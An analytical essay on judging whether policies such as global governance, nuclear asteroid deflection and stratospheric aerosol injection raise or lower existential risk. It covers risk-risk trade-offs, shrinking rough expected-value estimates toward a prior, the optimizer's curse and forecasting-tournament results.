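Many sweeping programmes would give international bodies more authority, and people who study existential risk disagree sharply about whether this would make the world safer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an easy way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, technological progress will eventually devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. With some black balls, a few people could cause the devastation, so the policing might have to reach everyone. Others could tempt a country to strike first, and stopping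 that might take an authority that no country could defy.

The economist Bryan Caplan described the opposite danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian regimes lost wars to outside powers or softened after a leader died, partly because their elites could see that people in freer countries lived better. A world government would have no outside rivals to defeat it or show its subjects an alternative. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His guess fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. These are personal judgements, but the gap between the last two shows how much his argument depends on whether any place remains outside the regime's control.

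History gives some support to Caplan. States have carried out many of the deadliest acts in history, often against their own people, and a global police force would be valuable to anyone who wanted to do so again. Governments also don't always use their power to solve problems well. Many national governments, for example, could end harmful subsidies but choose not to. A world government might even want dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom suggests that it could keep nuclear weapons to deter countries from breaking away.

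But Caplan's argument does not show that the present system is safe. If a black ball exists and only universal policing could contain it, a world of independent countries would eventually face disaster. Bostrom's supporters could also say that a world government might be democratic and limited, and that it would remove the danger of war between great powers.

The disagreement depends mostly on how likely such a technology is and whether anything milder could contain it. Vaccines and better detection, for example, might contain a pathogen without cameras in every home. Bostrom's definition of devastation matters too, because it includes the death of 15% of the world's population, which humanity could probably recover from. Such a disaster adds to existential risk only to the extent that humanity might never recover, whereas a permanent global tyranny counts in full. The case for extreme surveillance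 is therefore weaker than it looks, unless the technology could cause extinction.

Very few real programmes come close to world government. The Montreal Protocol coordinated nearly every country's use of certain chemicals without giving anyone control over their citizens. To place a programme between these extremes, an assessor can ask:

- Can a country leave, and would it be safe if it did?
- Does the same body detect violations, judge them and punish them?
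- Do its powers expire unless somebody outside it renews them?

The Great Reset gave the WEF no authority over any country, so the WEF had no means of creating the world dictatorship that some people feared. It is more worrying that a government might keep its pandemic surveillance. One government doing so would not create a global tyranny, but if many did, a future dictatorship would already have the equipment it needed to monitor people.

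### When the response to a risk is the danger

Fear of an existential catastrophe may push governments toward dangerous measures. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this response risk. Solar geoengineering and asteroid deflection are technological examples, since each could create a new danger while reducing an old one, but Cremer and Kemp worry mainly about political power. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen and hide their own authority. Extreme measures are easiest to justify against the threat of extinction, because it is the largest threat.

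Cremer and Kemp's main evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which they regard as the best test of how governments respond to an existential threat. The United States responded to the danger of sudden nuclear war by letting the president order an attack alone and building an enormous system of military secrecy. They argue that this made the country less democratic and not necessarily safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. That finding is suggestive, but governments may use more of these powers when they expect a disaster to be especially deadly for reasons that measures of severity miss.

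Cremer and Kemp apply the warning to Bostrom's paper, which imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. They argue that an aspiring autocrat could easily borrow such ideas, and that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Those who control the surveillance are also often the governments, armed forces and technology companies that create the dangers. Cremer and Kemp would prefer to ban some technologies outright and have citizens' assemblies review policies meant to reduce existential risk.

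Bostrom partly answers this in his paper. He says that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He does not say that the world should introduce freedom tags now, or that they would be a good idea on balance. Cremer and Kemp could fairly answer that politicians drop such qualifications when they borrow an idea.

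Cremer and Kemp's own proposals also carry response risks. Voters in democracies have tolerated large nuclear arsenals for decades, and people who do not yet exist cannot take part in a citizens' assembly. Replacing surveillance with bans would also be difficult. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 treaty against military weather modification as a success, but the Biological Weapons Convention, also a ban, had no inspections, so the Soviet Union was able to violate it for two decades. A dependable ban on engineering pathogens would need inspectors with access to private laboratories, so its drafters would have to decide who controls the inspectors and when their powers expire.

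## Comparing a risk reduced with a risk created

A dependable ban on engineering pathogens would make a man-made pandemic less likely, but the inspectors who enforced it could also help a government to control its citizens. An assessor who has traced both mechanisms still has to work out which effect is larger. The standard method is risk-risk trade-off analysis, which Graham and Wiener set out in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. The risk that a policy aims to reduce is the target risk. Countervailing risks are those that the policy creates or increases, and co-benefits are reductions in risks other than the target. For existential risk,

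net effect = countervailing risks − reduction in target risk − co-benefits

with every term in basis points over the same period.

A policy that creates a countervailing risk may still be worth adopting. In *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025) point out that the new risk may be small compared with the reduction in the target risk. If it is large, a different design may do better, and they recommend looking for "risk-superior" options that lower several risks at once.

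Graham and Wiener distinguished four types of trade-off. The examples here come from Sovacool (2024), in *The low‐carbon risk society*.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same risk, same people | A ban on a cancer-causing fungicide lets fungi spread other cancer-causing compounds in food |
| Substitution | New risk, same people | The ban raises food prices, so shoppers eat cheaper, saltier food and more of them get heart disease |
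| Transfer | Same risk, other people | A factory stops releasing toxic fumes but sends toxic waste to a landfill near someone else |
| Transformation | New risk, other people | Closing the factory protects its neighbours but puts its workers out of a job |

Everyone alive bears an existential risk, so exposure differs little between groups of people living at the same time, but it can still differ between generations. A policy that makes the next 30 years safer by leaving a dangerous system for later generations to maintain transfers risk to them.

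### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A spacecraft could push an asteroid off a collision course by exploding a nuclear device near it. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, asked whether a programme to do this would raise or lower overall risk. The target risk is a collision with Earth. The countervailing risk is nuclear war or another violent conflict, since the programme would give governments a reason to keep nuclear explosives.

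How much collision risk the programme removes depends on the baseline. In the simulations of *The Deflector Selector* (2018), nuclear explosives were the most effective of three methods against every group of objects, but ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft was nearly as effective for some groups. Baum assumes that space agencies would use the non-nuclear methods anyway, so they might need nuclear devices only for the largest and most imminent collisions. *Enhanced Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Large Potentially Hazardous Asteroids* also describes a nuclear explosion as the only feasible option against a large asteroid when the warning time is short. An assessor who compared the programme with having no defence would credit it with many deflections that other methods could have achieved.

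Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but the death toll from an impact is less certain. Based on figures from Willis and colleagues, a perfect defence against asteroids about 3 kilometres across would lower existential risk by at most 0.03 basis points over 30 years.

The risk of nuclear war is much harder to measure. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) cites estimates of between 0.3% and 3% a year, and suggests that these may now be too low. Estimating how an asteroid programme would change that risk is even harder. Baum writes in a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, that it isn't even clear whether nuclear weapons raise or lower the risk from violent conflict. They make major wars more destructive but may also deter countries from starting them.

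Suppose that nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, and that one nuclear war in a hundred (an invented figure) leads to an existential catastrophe. The chance of at least one nuclear war in 30 years is then about 26%, which contributes about 26 basis points of existential risk. An asteroid programme that raised the chance of war by one part in 900 would cancel its entire 0.03-basis-point reduction in risk. The break-even increase would be about one part in 300 if the annual chance of war were 0.3%, and about one part in 2,000 if it were 3%.

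So the risk reduction that astronomers can measure barely affects the verdict. Unless the programme's effect on war is extremely small, it determines whether the programme raises or lowers overall risk. An assessor who left out war because nobody could quantify it would be treating that effect as zero, and would conclude that the programme helps.

Baum thinks, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk on balance. In a 2015 article, which Transcend republished as *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, he had already called the asteroid risk small compared with the risk from nuclear weapons and worried that keeping a stockpile for asteroids could hinder disarmament.

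His later work weakens that worry for the near future. GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, which describes a 2021 follow-up paper, explains that the conflict with disarmament would matter only once the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than now. Over the next 30 years, the more important harms may be a weaker taboo against nuclear weapons and damage to treaties. Palmer (2025) notes that testing a nuclear explosion in space would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and that a launch accident could spread radioactive material through the atmosphere.

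The follow-up paper also discusses how planetary defence could reduce the risk of a government mistaking an asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliating. An asteroid that exploded above the Bering Sea in 2018 released 173 kilotons of energy, and Baum lists seven events since 1990 that could have caused such a mistake. Better telescopes and a system for warning the armed forces would make such a war less likely and give space agencies more time to use non-nuclear methods. This looks like a risk-superior option, though Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*, cautions that even the best astronomy cannot detect every significant asteroid in time.

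### Two verdicts on cooling the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles, probably sulphates, into the upper atmosphere. Volcanoes sometimes do the same. *Solar radiation modification* (2022), a report by Tyler Felgenhauer and colleagues, notes that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about 0.3 to 0.5°C over the next two years. The particles would offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. If people stopped spraying while the gases remained, the offset warming would return within years, which researchers call termination shock.

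Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, asked whether scientists should research the method, assuming that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. He put the existential risk from the environmental effects of climate change at somewhere between less than 1% and 3.5%, and thought injection could eliminate it. Injection could also prevent some wars that extreme warming might cause. But it would bring new risks of conflict between countries, which are very hard to quantify, and it might make governments less willing to cut emissions. Halstead judged that others had overstated the dangers of termination shock and of one country acting alone. He concluded that the decision was deeply uncertain, but that there was a tentative case for research that focused first on security and governance.

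Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, were more worried. They sorted the ways in which injection could contribute to a global catastrophe into four streams:

1. **Direct harm.** The particles might damage ecosystems badly enough to cause a catastrophe on their own. Tang and Kemp found many possible side effects, such as weaker monsoon rains, but none that seemed remotely capable of this.
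2. **Interaction with other hazards.** Injection could make another disaster worse. After a nuclear war, the particles would add to the cooling from smoke, and the end of spraying would then bring rapid heating.
3. **Systemic risk.** Small strains on farming, health and international politics could spread from one to another. For example, a change in rainfall could raise food prices, which could lead to violence.
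4. **Latent risk.** The hidden warming does little damage while the spraying continues, but a disaster that stopped the spraying would release it.

They judged latent risk the largest concern. Injection would make the likely climate outcomes milder, but some unlikely ones much worse.

The framework is useful for other initiatives too. For instance, pandemic surveillance that a later dictatorship could inherit is a latent risk. But the streams overlap, as Tang and Kemp acknowledge. Termination shock after a nuclear war belongs to both the second and fourth streams, so an assessor who added up separate estimates for each stream would count it twice.

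### Why the verdicts differ

Tang and Kemp were partly answering a different question from Halstead, who was deciding about research and used existential risk as his standard. They examined actual use, and their standard was global catastrophic risk, which they defined as a plausible loss of 10–25% of the world's population together with disruption to at least one critical global system. Termination shock could easily meet that standard without being an existential catastrophe. Tang and Kemp also did not compare injection with the climate change it would prevent, so their paper does not show that injection would raise risk on balance.

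They do disagree about termination shock itself. Tang and Kemp reply to several writers who think it is overstated, mainly Parker and Irvine (2018). The table compares each side's premises.

| Premise | Termination shock is overstated | Latent risk is the largest concern |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of warming hidden | Small | Large, because governments would probably turn to injection in an emergency |
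| Restarting after a disaster | Possible within months and affordable | Possibly delayed for years |
| Governance | Countries cooperate and respond rationally | Countries quarrel, change their aims and neglect backup systems |
| Chance of a large enough disaster | Very low | Substantial over several decades |

A small amount of hidden warming cannot cause much of a shock. Parker and Irvine define termination shock as warming of at least 0.3°C per decade, which according to Tang and Kemp implies hiding about 0.6°C. Another proposed threshold implies about 0.4°C. Tang and Kemp accept that well-coordinated use of a small amount would bring negligible risks, but they worry that governments would wait until the world was very hot and then use a lot.

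This may be right, but it also changes the baseline. If the world is hot enough to make governments desperate, doing without injection is also unusually dangerous. Heavy, badly governed injection should therefore be compared with severe warming under equally bad government, not with the milder warming most people expect.

The most important disagreement is probably over how soon injection could resume. About half of the particles would remain after eight months, so governments would have several months to restart injection before a shock began. Parker and Irvine argue that countries could afford to restart it even after losing 75% of their income. Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to do things that are obviously worth the money. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost $18 billion to $120 billion and produced $17.4 trillion in benefits,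 yet production stayed low.

The vaccine example is good evidence against assuming that governments act rationally. It is weaker evidence about whether they would restart injection, because much of the benefit of extra vaccine would have gone to people in other countries, while a government that let the spraying lapse would be heating its own country. Restarting also depends on the type of disaster. A recession would leave aircraft and runways intact, but a nuclear war or an extreme solar storm could disable aircraft, satellites and electricity supplies for months or years, and governments would have more urgent problems than the climate.

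An invented example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose that injection would lower existential risk from warming by 50 basis points over 50 years. There is a 30% chance that a disaster stops the spraying in that time, and a failure to restart it would add 5 percentage points to existential risk. Then

added risk = 30% × P(governments fail to restart in time) × 5%

If the chance of failure is 10%, the initiative adds 15 basis points of risk and removes 50, for a net reduction of 35 basis points. If the chance is 60%, it adds 90 and still removes 50, for a net increase of 40. The initiative increases risk overall when the chance of failure is above one in three. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether it reduces risk, because one has more confidence in how governments would act after a disaster.

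The chance of a large enough disaster is also very uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite estimates ranging from 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a large solar storm over roughly the next decade. If those rates stayed constant, the chance over 50 years would be between about 2% and 68%. But only the extra harm from termination counts against injection, since the solar storm would have happened anyway.

### Treating both sides alike

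Later work has mostly improved the comparison without settling whether injection would raise or lower total risk. In a 2022 report, Felgenhauer and colleagues applied Graham and Wiener's method to injection and suggested that total risk might be lowest with a low or intermediate amount. Such a programme would reduce peak warming while emissions cuts and carbon dioxide removal took effect.

McLaren's *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* criticised the report for treating the two sides unequally. The report spent ten pages on physical effects but only about three on social and political ones. It also assumed that good governance could contain the dangers of injection, although governments have so far failed to govern climate change well, and it included no scenario in which injection raised risk overall. McLaren has signed a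 proposal for an international agreement not to use the technology, but the criticism seems fair whether or not one supports that proposal.

McLaren also objects to treating warming and injection as the only two choices, when governments could cut emissions faster. Defenders of the method largely accept this. SRM360's *Risk-Risk Analysis*, which credits Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, describes a simple comparison of the climate with and without injection, and a more thorough one that includes emissions cuts, carbon removal, adaptation and public behaviour.

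Nobody knows whether the prospect of injection would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Wiener and colleagues report mixed findings, with many studies finding no effect or the opposite effect. *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* (2026), by Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues, therefore allows for both possibilities. It argues for modelling politics and climate together, because stopping the spraying would change the climate about as quickly as governments could respond. A reviewer, Daniele Visioni, objected that researchers had already simulated sudden termination, delayed use and countries acting alone. Sanderson and colleagues accepted this but replied that those simulations fixed the political events in advance instead of letting governments react to the results.

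In *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification*, Futerman and Beard describe a meeting in Cambridge in March 2023 where participants thought solar radiation modification could either raise or lower catastrophic risk. They do not attempt to say which is more likely, but they conclude that social and political systems will matter as much as physical ones.

The research that Halstead discussed has attracted a lot of money. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, lists about €127 million of funding for 2025, including about €50 million for Stardust Solutions, a company that hopes to make a business of the technology. Halstead's tentative case was for research that began with security and governance, so it does not support commercial development.

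McLaren's complaint about unequal treatment also applies to arguments about the Great Reset. A supporter might compare governments that skilfully coordinate their taxes and investments under the programme with governments that let inequality and emissions grow without it. But governments capable of that much coordination would probably do something useful without the programme. A critic might compare a government that abuses pandemic surveillance under the Great Reset with one that respects civil liberties without it, but a government inclined to abuse surveillance would probably find another excuse. Both the supporter and the critic change the character of the government along with the programme, so they credit or blame the programme for differences between the governments.

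### Comparing worst cases

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, people can still use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tang and Kemp mention the rule but doubt that it is suitable here. McLaren notes that maximin would rule out aerosol injection, because termination shock could be worse than the warming that injection had hidden.

That result depends on leaving the worst climate outcomes out of the comparison. If Halstead is right that warming itself carries some existential risk, the worst outcome without injection is also an existential catastrophe, and the two options tie under maximin. The asteroid programme has the same problem, because the worst case without nuclear devices is a huge asteroid that astronomers discover too late for any other method, and the worst case with them is a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers.

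Such ties will be common when the standard is existential risk, because an existential catastrophe is possible with or without almost any initiative. An assessor could break a tie by ranking the catastrophes, for example by treating permanent tyranny as worse than extinction. But then a programme that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 1% would fail the test if it created even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent tyranny where there had been none.

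Tang and Kemp avoid the most far-fetched cases by considering only plausible events. This is sensible, but deciding what is plausible still requires a judgment about probability. Someone who accepts the 20.3% estimate for a solar storm will include it, while someone who accepts the 0.46% estimate may not.

Worst cases are more useful for designing a policy than for judging whether it reduces risk overall. If countries agreed never to offset more than 0.4°C of warming with solar geoengineering, even a sudden stop should cause little or no termination shock. But they would give up some of the possible benefit, and Tang and Kemp warn that later governments might raise the limit.

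## Deciding whether the evidence supports a numerical estimate

Nobody knows how likely governments would be to restart aerosol injection after a disaster. Estimating injection's net effect on existential risk in basis points would require guessing that probability, and the guess could determine whether injection seemed to lower risk or raise it. Some guessing is unavoidable, but an estimate that depends on too many guesses doesn't mean much. In that case, an assessor should report something more modest, such as the direction of a single effect.

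### A minimum standard

There is no accepted rule for when a net effect is worth calculating. The test below combines the steps that come before the calculation, and a stricter version could also be reasonable. A numerical estimate is worth making if the assessor has all five items.

| Item | Evidence that meets it | What to report if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specified versions | Documents or promises that support named actors, instruments and dates, with a probability for each version | The initiative is too vague to judge, with a list of the missing details |
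| A mechanism whose direction has support | Data, models or past cases showing that each link pushes the way the chain claims | No known route to a change in existential risk |
| A stated baseline | Trends from before the launch and a dated list of policies already under way | The effect of the policy, with a warning that the initiative may not have caused it |
| A searched list of harms | A record of who looked, including at least one critic, and which kinds of harm they considered | The benefits alone, labelled as a best case |
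| Bounds on each size | A highest and a lowest defensible value for every important effect, with reasons | The direction of each effect, and no total |

The evidence for a mechanism needs to show only whether it raises or lowers the risk, which is often much easier to establish than the size of the effect. For example, less extreme warming is very unlikely to increase the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation, but nobody can say how much it reduces that risk.

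Bounds are usually easier to find for benefits than for harms. A programme cannot remove more of a risk than exists, so a good estimate of the target risk also limits the benefit. Harms have no such limit. If an assessor can cap the benefit at 0.1 basis points but can only say that a backlash would raise risk "somewhat", they cannot calculate the net effect.

An assessor can meet most of this standard for the Great Reset by writing out its versions, tracing a supported mechanism from the fuel subsidy, dating much of the baseline and listing the harms. But the assessor can't set bounds on the effect, because nobody has measured how far the backlash made people less willing to follow health advice, or knows how often a collapse would be permanent. The assessor can say that ending a subsidy through the programme would probably lower risk slightly and that the backlash probably raised it, but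 should not give a number for the total effect.

### Why a rough estimate can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate shouldn't be taken at face value, even if it is equally likely to be too high or too low. One of his examples is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would rightly prefer the second, because three reviews are weak evidence and very few restaurants are perfect.

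The same reasoning applies to initiatives. Before doing any calculation, an assessor has some idea of how much initiatives usually change existential risk. This is the prior. If it is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and the errors in the calculation also follow a normal distribution, then

adjusted estimate = raw estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

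Suppose an assessor calculates that an initiative would lower existential risk by 50 basis points. The prior has a standard deviation of 1 basis point, so about two-thirds of initiatives change the risk by less than that. The calculation's error has a standard deviation of 10 basis points. The variances are the squares of these standard deviations, 1 and 100, so the adjusted estimate is 50 × 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 0.5 basis points, a hundredth of the calculated figure.

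A larger claimed reduction can lead to a smaller adjusted estimate. If the error is as large as the estimate, a raw estimate of X becomes X ÷ (X² + 1). A claimed reduction of 1 basis point shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Cutting a speculative estimate by 90% to be cautious may therefore still leave it far too high.

The weak point is the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that normal and similar distributions don't suit cases of this kind. Many things have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution implies. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of American share prices. Their largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, compared with the roughly 16% expected under a normal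 distribution.

In the worked example, if the prior and the error were both right, a raw estimate as large as 50 would turn up less than once in a million calculations, so seeing one is a reason to doubt those assumptions. If the assessor instead thinks that 1% of initiatives belong to an unusually powerful group whose effects have a standard deviation of 50, the adjusted estimate rises from 0.5 to about 48. But if the calculation's error also has a standard deviation of 50, which seems more realistic for a long chain of guesses, the adjusted estimate falls to about 0.25. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds up well for very rough estimates, but much less well for fairly precise ones.

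### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate is a second source of exaggeration. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option often ranks first partly through a favourable error. If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2.

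The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may still be the right choice, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate. That is true when all the estimates are about equally reliable, but when they are not, the curse can also lead to bad choices. The blogger titotal showed this in *The best cause will disappoint you* with a simulation of 30 imaginary charities. Half had well-grounded estimates and half had speculative ones with errors four times as large, though neither group was better on average. Choosing the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

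The correction uses Karnofsky's formula. In the simulation, multiplying the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2 led to better choices than either simple rule. The correction is hard to apply in real life because nobody observes the true effects, so nobody knows how widely they vary. GiveWell makes a cruder adjustment in at least one case, multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

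The optimizer's curse can also inflate the estimate for a single initiative. A foundation may have picked the initiative out of 30 because a quick calculation looked impressive, or the assessor may have tried five models and kept the one with the most striking result. It helps to record how many initiatives and models were considered.

### One long chain or several separate arguments

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. Sequence thinking multiplies best guesses along one chain of reasoning and accepts the result. Cluster thinking considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of any that is very uncertain, however extreme its conclusion.

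When an estimate is made by multiplying several probabilities, one bad guess can make it badly wrong. Karnofsky gives the example of economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. It depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought was 50% to 80% likely. At 65% each, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If one of them really had a chance of 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 5 million, however carefully Hanson had estimated the other nine. Leaving out a necessary proposition can cause an equally large error.

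Separate arguments help because their errors partly cancel. If four independent calculations each gave 50 basis points with an error of 10, their average would have an error of 5, and the adjusted estimate in the earlier example would rise from 0.5 to about 1.9 basis points. But if the calculations all relied on the same guess about how often a collapse is permanent, averaging them would not reduce any error in that guess.

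Four arguments might apply to the Great Reset. The chain from the fuel subsidy suggests a small benefit if a government acts. The record of voluntary commitments and the World Economic Forum's own history suggest that little will happen, and the course of the backlash suggests some harm. Together, these arguments make a large benefit look very unlikely, which the subsidy chain alone could not have shown.

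Cluster thinking would give little extra weight to an uncertain argument for an enormous effect, even if the argument were correct. Karnofsky accepts that explicit chains of reasoning are better for discovering surprising conclusions and for letting others find mistakes. titotal adds that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling introduces new errors and can make the optimizer's curse worse. It seems best to write out the chain and then use the other arguments to decide how far to trust it.

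### How well people forecast

When data are lacking, assessors usually turn to expert judgement. The largest test of such judgement on existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions about the next year or two. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions with fellow specialists or fellow superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because no one would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, they also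 rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The specialists may not represent their fields, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

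By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate, and both far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and assuming that trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat assuming that trends would continue.

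Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. An assessor who had relied on either group's forecasts to judge a plan involving these technologies would have been badly wrong about the near future.

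The more accurate forecasters did not agree about existential risk, so an assessor cannot rely on them for an estimate. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, recommends tracking accuracy on milestones 6 to 24 months away, but notes that nobody yet knows how to extend such methods to distant questions.

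These forecasts also concern levels of risk, while the net effect is a difference. One way to ask about a difference is with a pair of conditional questions: how likely is an existential catastrophe by 2100 if governments adopt a programme, and how likely is it if they don't? Such pairs have three problems:

- The answers may differ only because governments that adopt such programmes tend to be on good terms already.
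- Only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can ever score the other forecast.
- The effect may be too small to show up. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest percentage point will give the same answer to both questions if the programme changes the risk by 5 basis points.

Conditional questions work better for the early links of a causal chain. One example is "If ten governments sign, how many will have ended a fuel subsidy three years later?" A forecaster can compare this case with past agreements, and people can check the answer.

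There is much less evidence on how well people predict the effects of policies. Researchers have tried "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, on questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies. It did as well as ordinary scoring. It is therefore a reasonable way to get careful answers to questions that nobody can check, but forecasters who share a mistake will also score well.

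### The dispute over existential-risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such forecasts at all. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the number from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. The median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters.

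They argue that a good track record cannot justify these judgements, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerating small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

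The wording of a question can affect an estimate as much as the evidence does. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

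The most important reply is that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Phillips-Robins compares it to a person at a crossing, who must either cross or wait. Doing nothing also relies on a judgment about how likely the danger is, and writing that probability down at least lets others criticise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a bad number may persuade people more than an honest admission of ignorance. Phillips-Robins partly accepts this, and wants agencies to give a convincing argument in words for any calculation that depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

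Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also be high, and asked why the policies should not have to help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A claim about whether a policy raises or lowers risk needs the same kind of support in either direction.

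Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, which they can't learn from the overall risk. The dispute therefore matters less for judging initiatives, but it still matters when one risk has to be weighed against another. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. That is a reduction of 30 basis points on the AI experts' median and 3.8 on the superforecasters', so both groups would agree that it helps. If the programme also raised the risk from war by 10 basis points, the experts would see a net reduction of 20 and the superforecasters a net increase of about 6.

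*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a middle way in which experts report how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much is ignorance, with the three adding up to one. For example, if a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the evidence guarantees only a one-in-six chance of a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six. Similarly, a forecast of 25% could come from someone who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or from someone who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the rest.

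An assessor could report in the same way whether an initiative raises or lowers existential risk. This would show readers how much of the verdict comes from evidence, though it would not help someone who knows almost nothing decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability alone should not settle whether to adopt a costly policy. Their argument is a much weaker reason to avoid making private estimates, and they say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

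### Break-even analysis

American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major rules under White House guidance called Circular A-4. Its 2003 version recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot quantify something important. Officials work out how large the missing quantity would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs, then judge whether the true value is probably above or below that.

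The Department of Homeland Security has often used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism, because nobody can say how many attacks a rule will prevent. A rule that costs $100 million a year breaks even if, every 50 years, it prevents one attack that would have done $5 billion of damage. Officials may find it much easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate how many attacks the rule will prevent.

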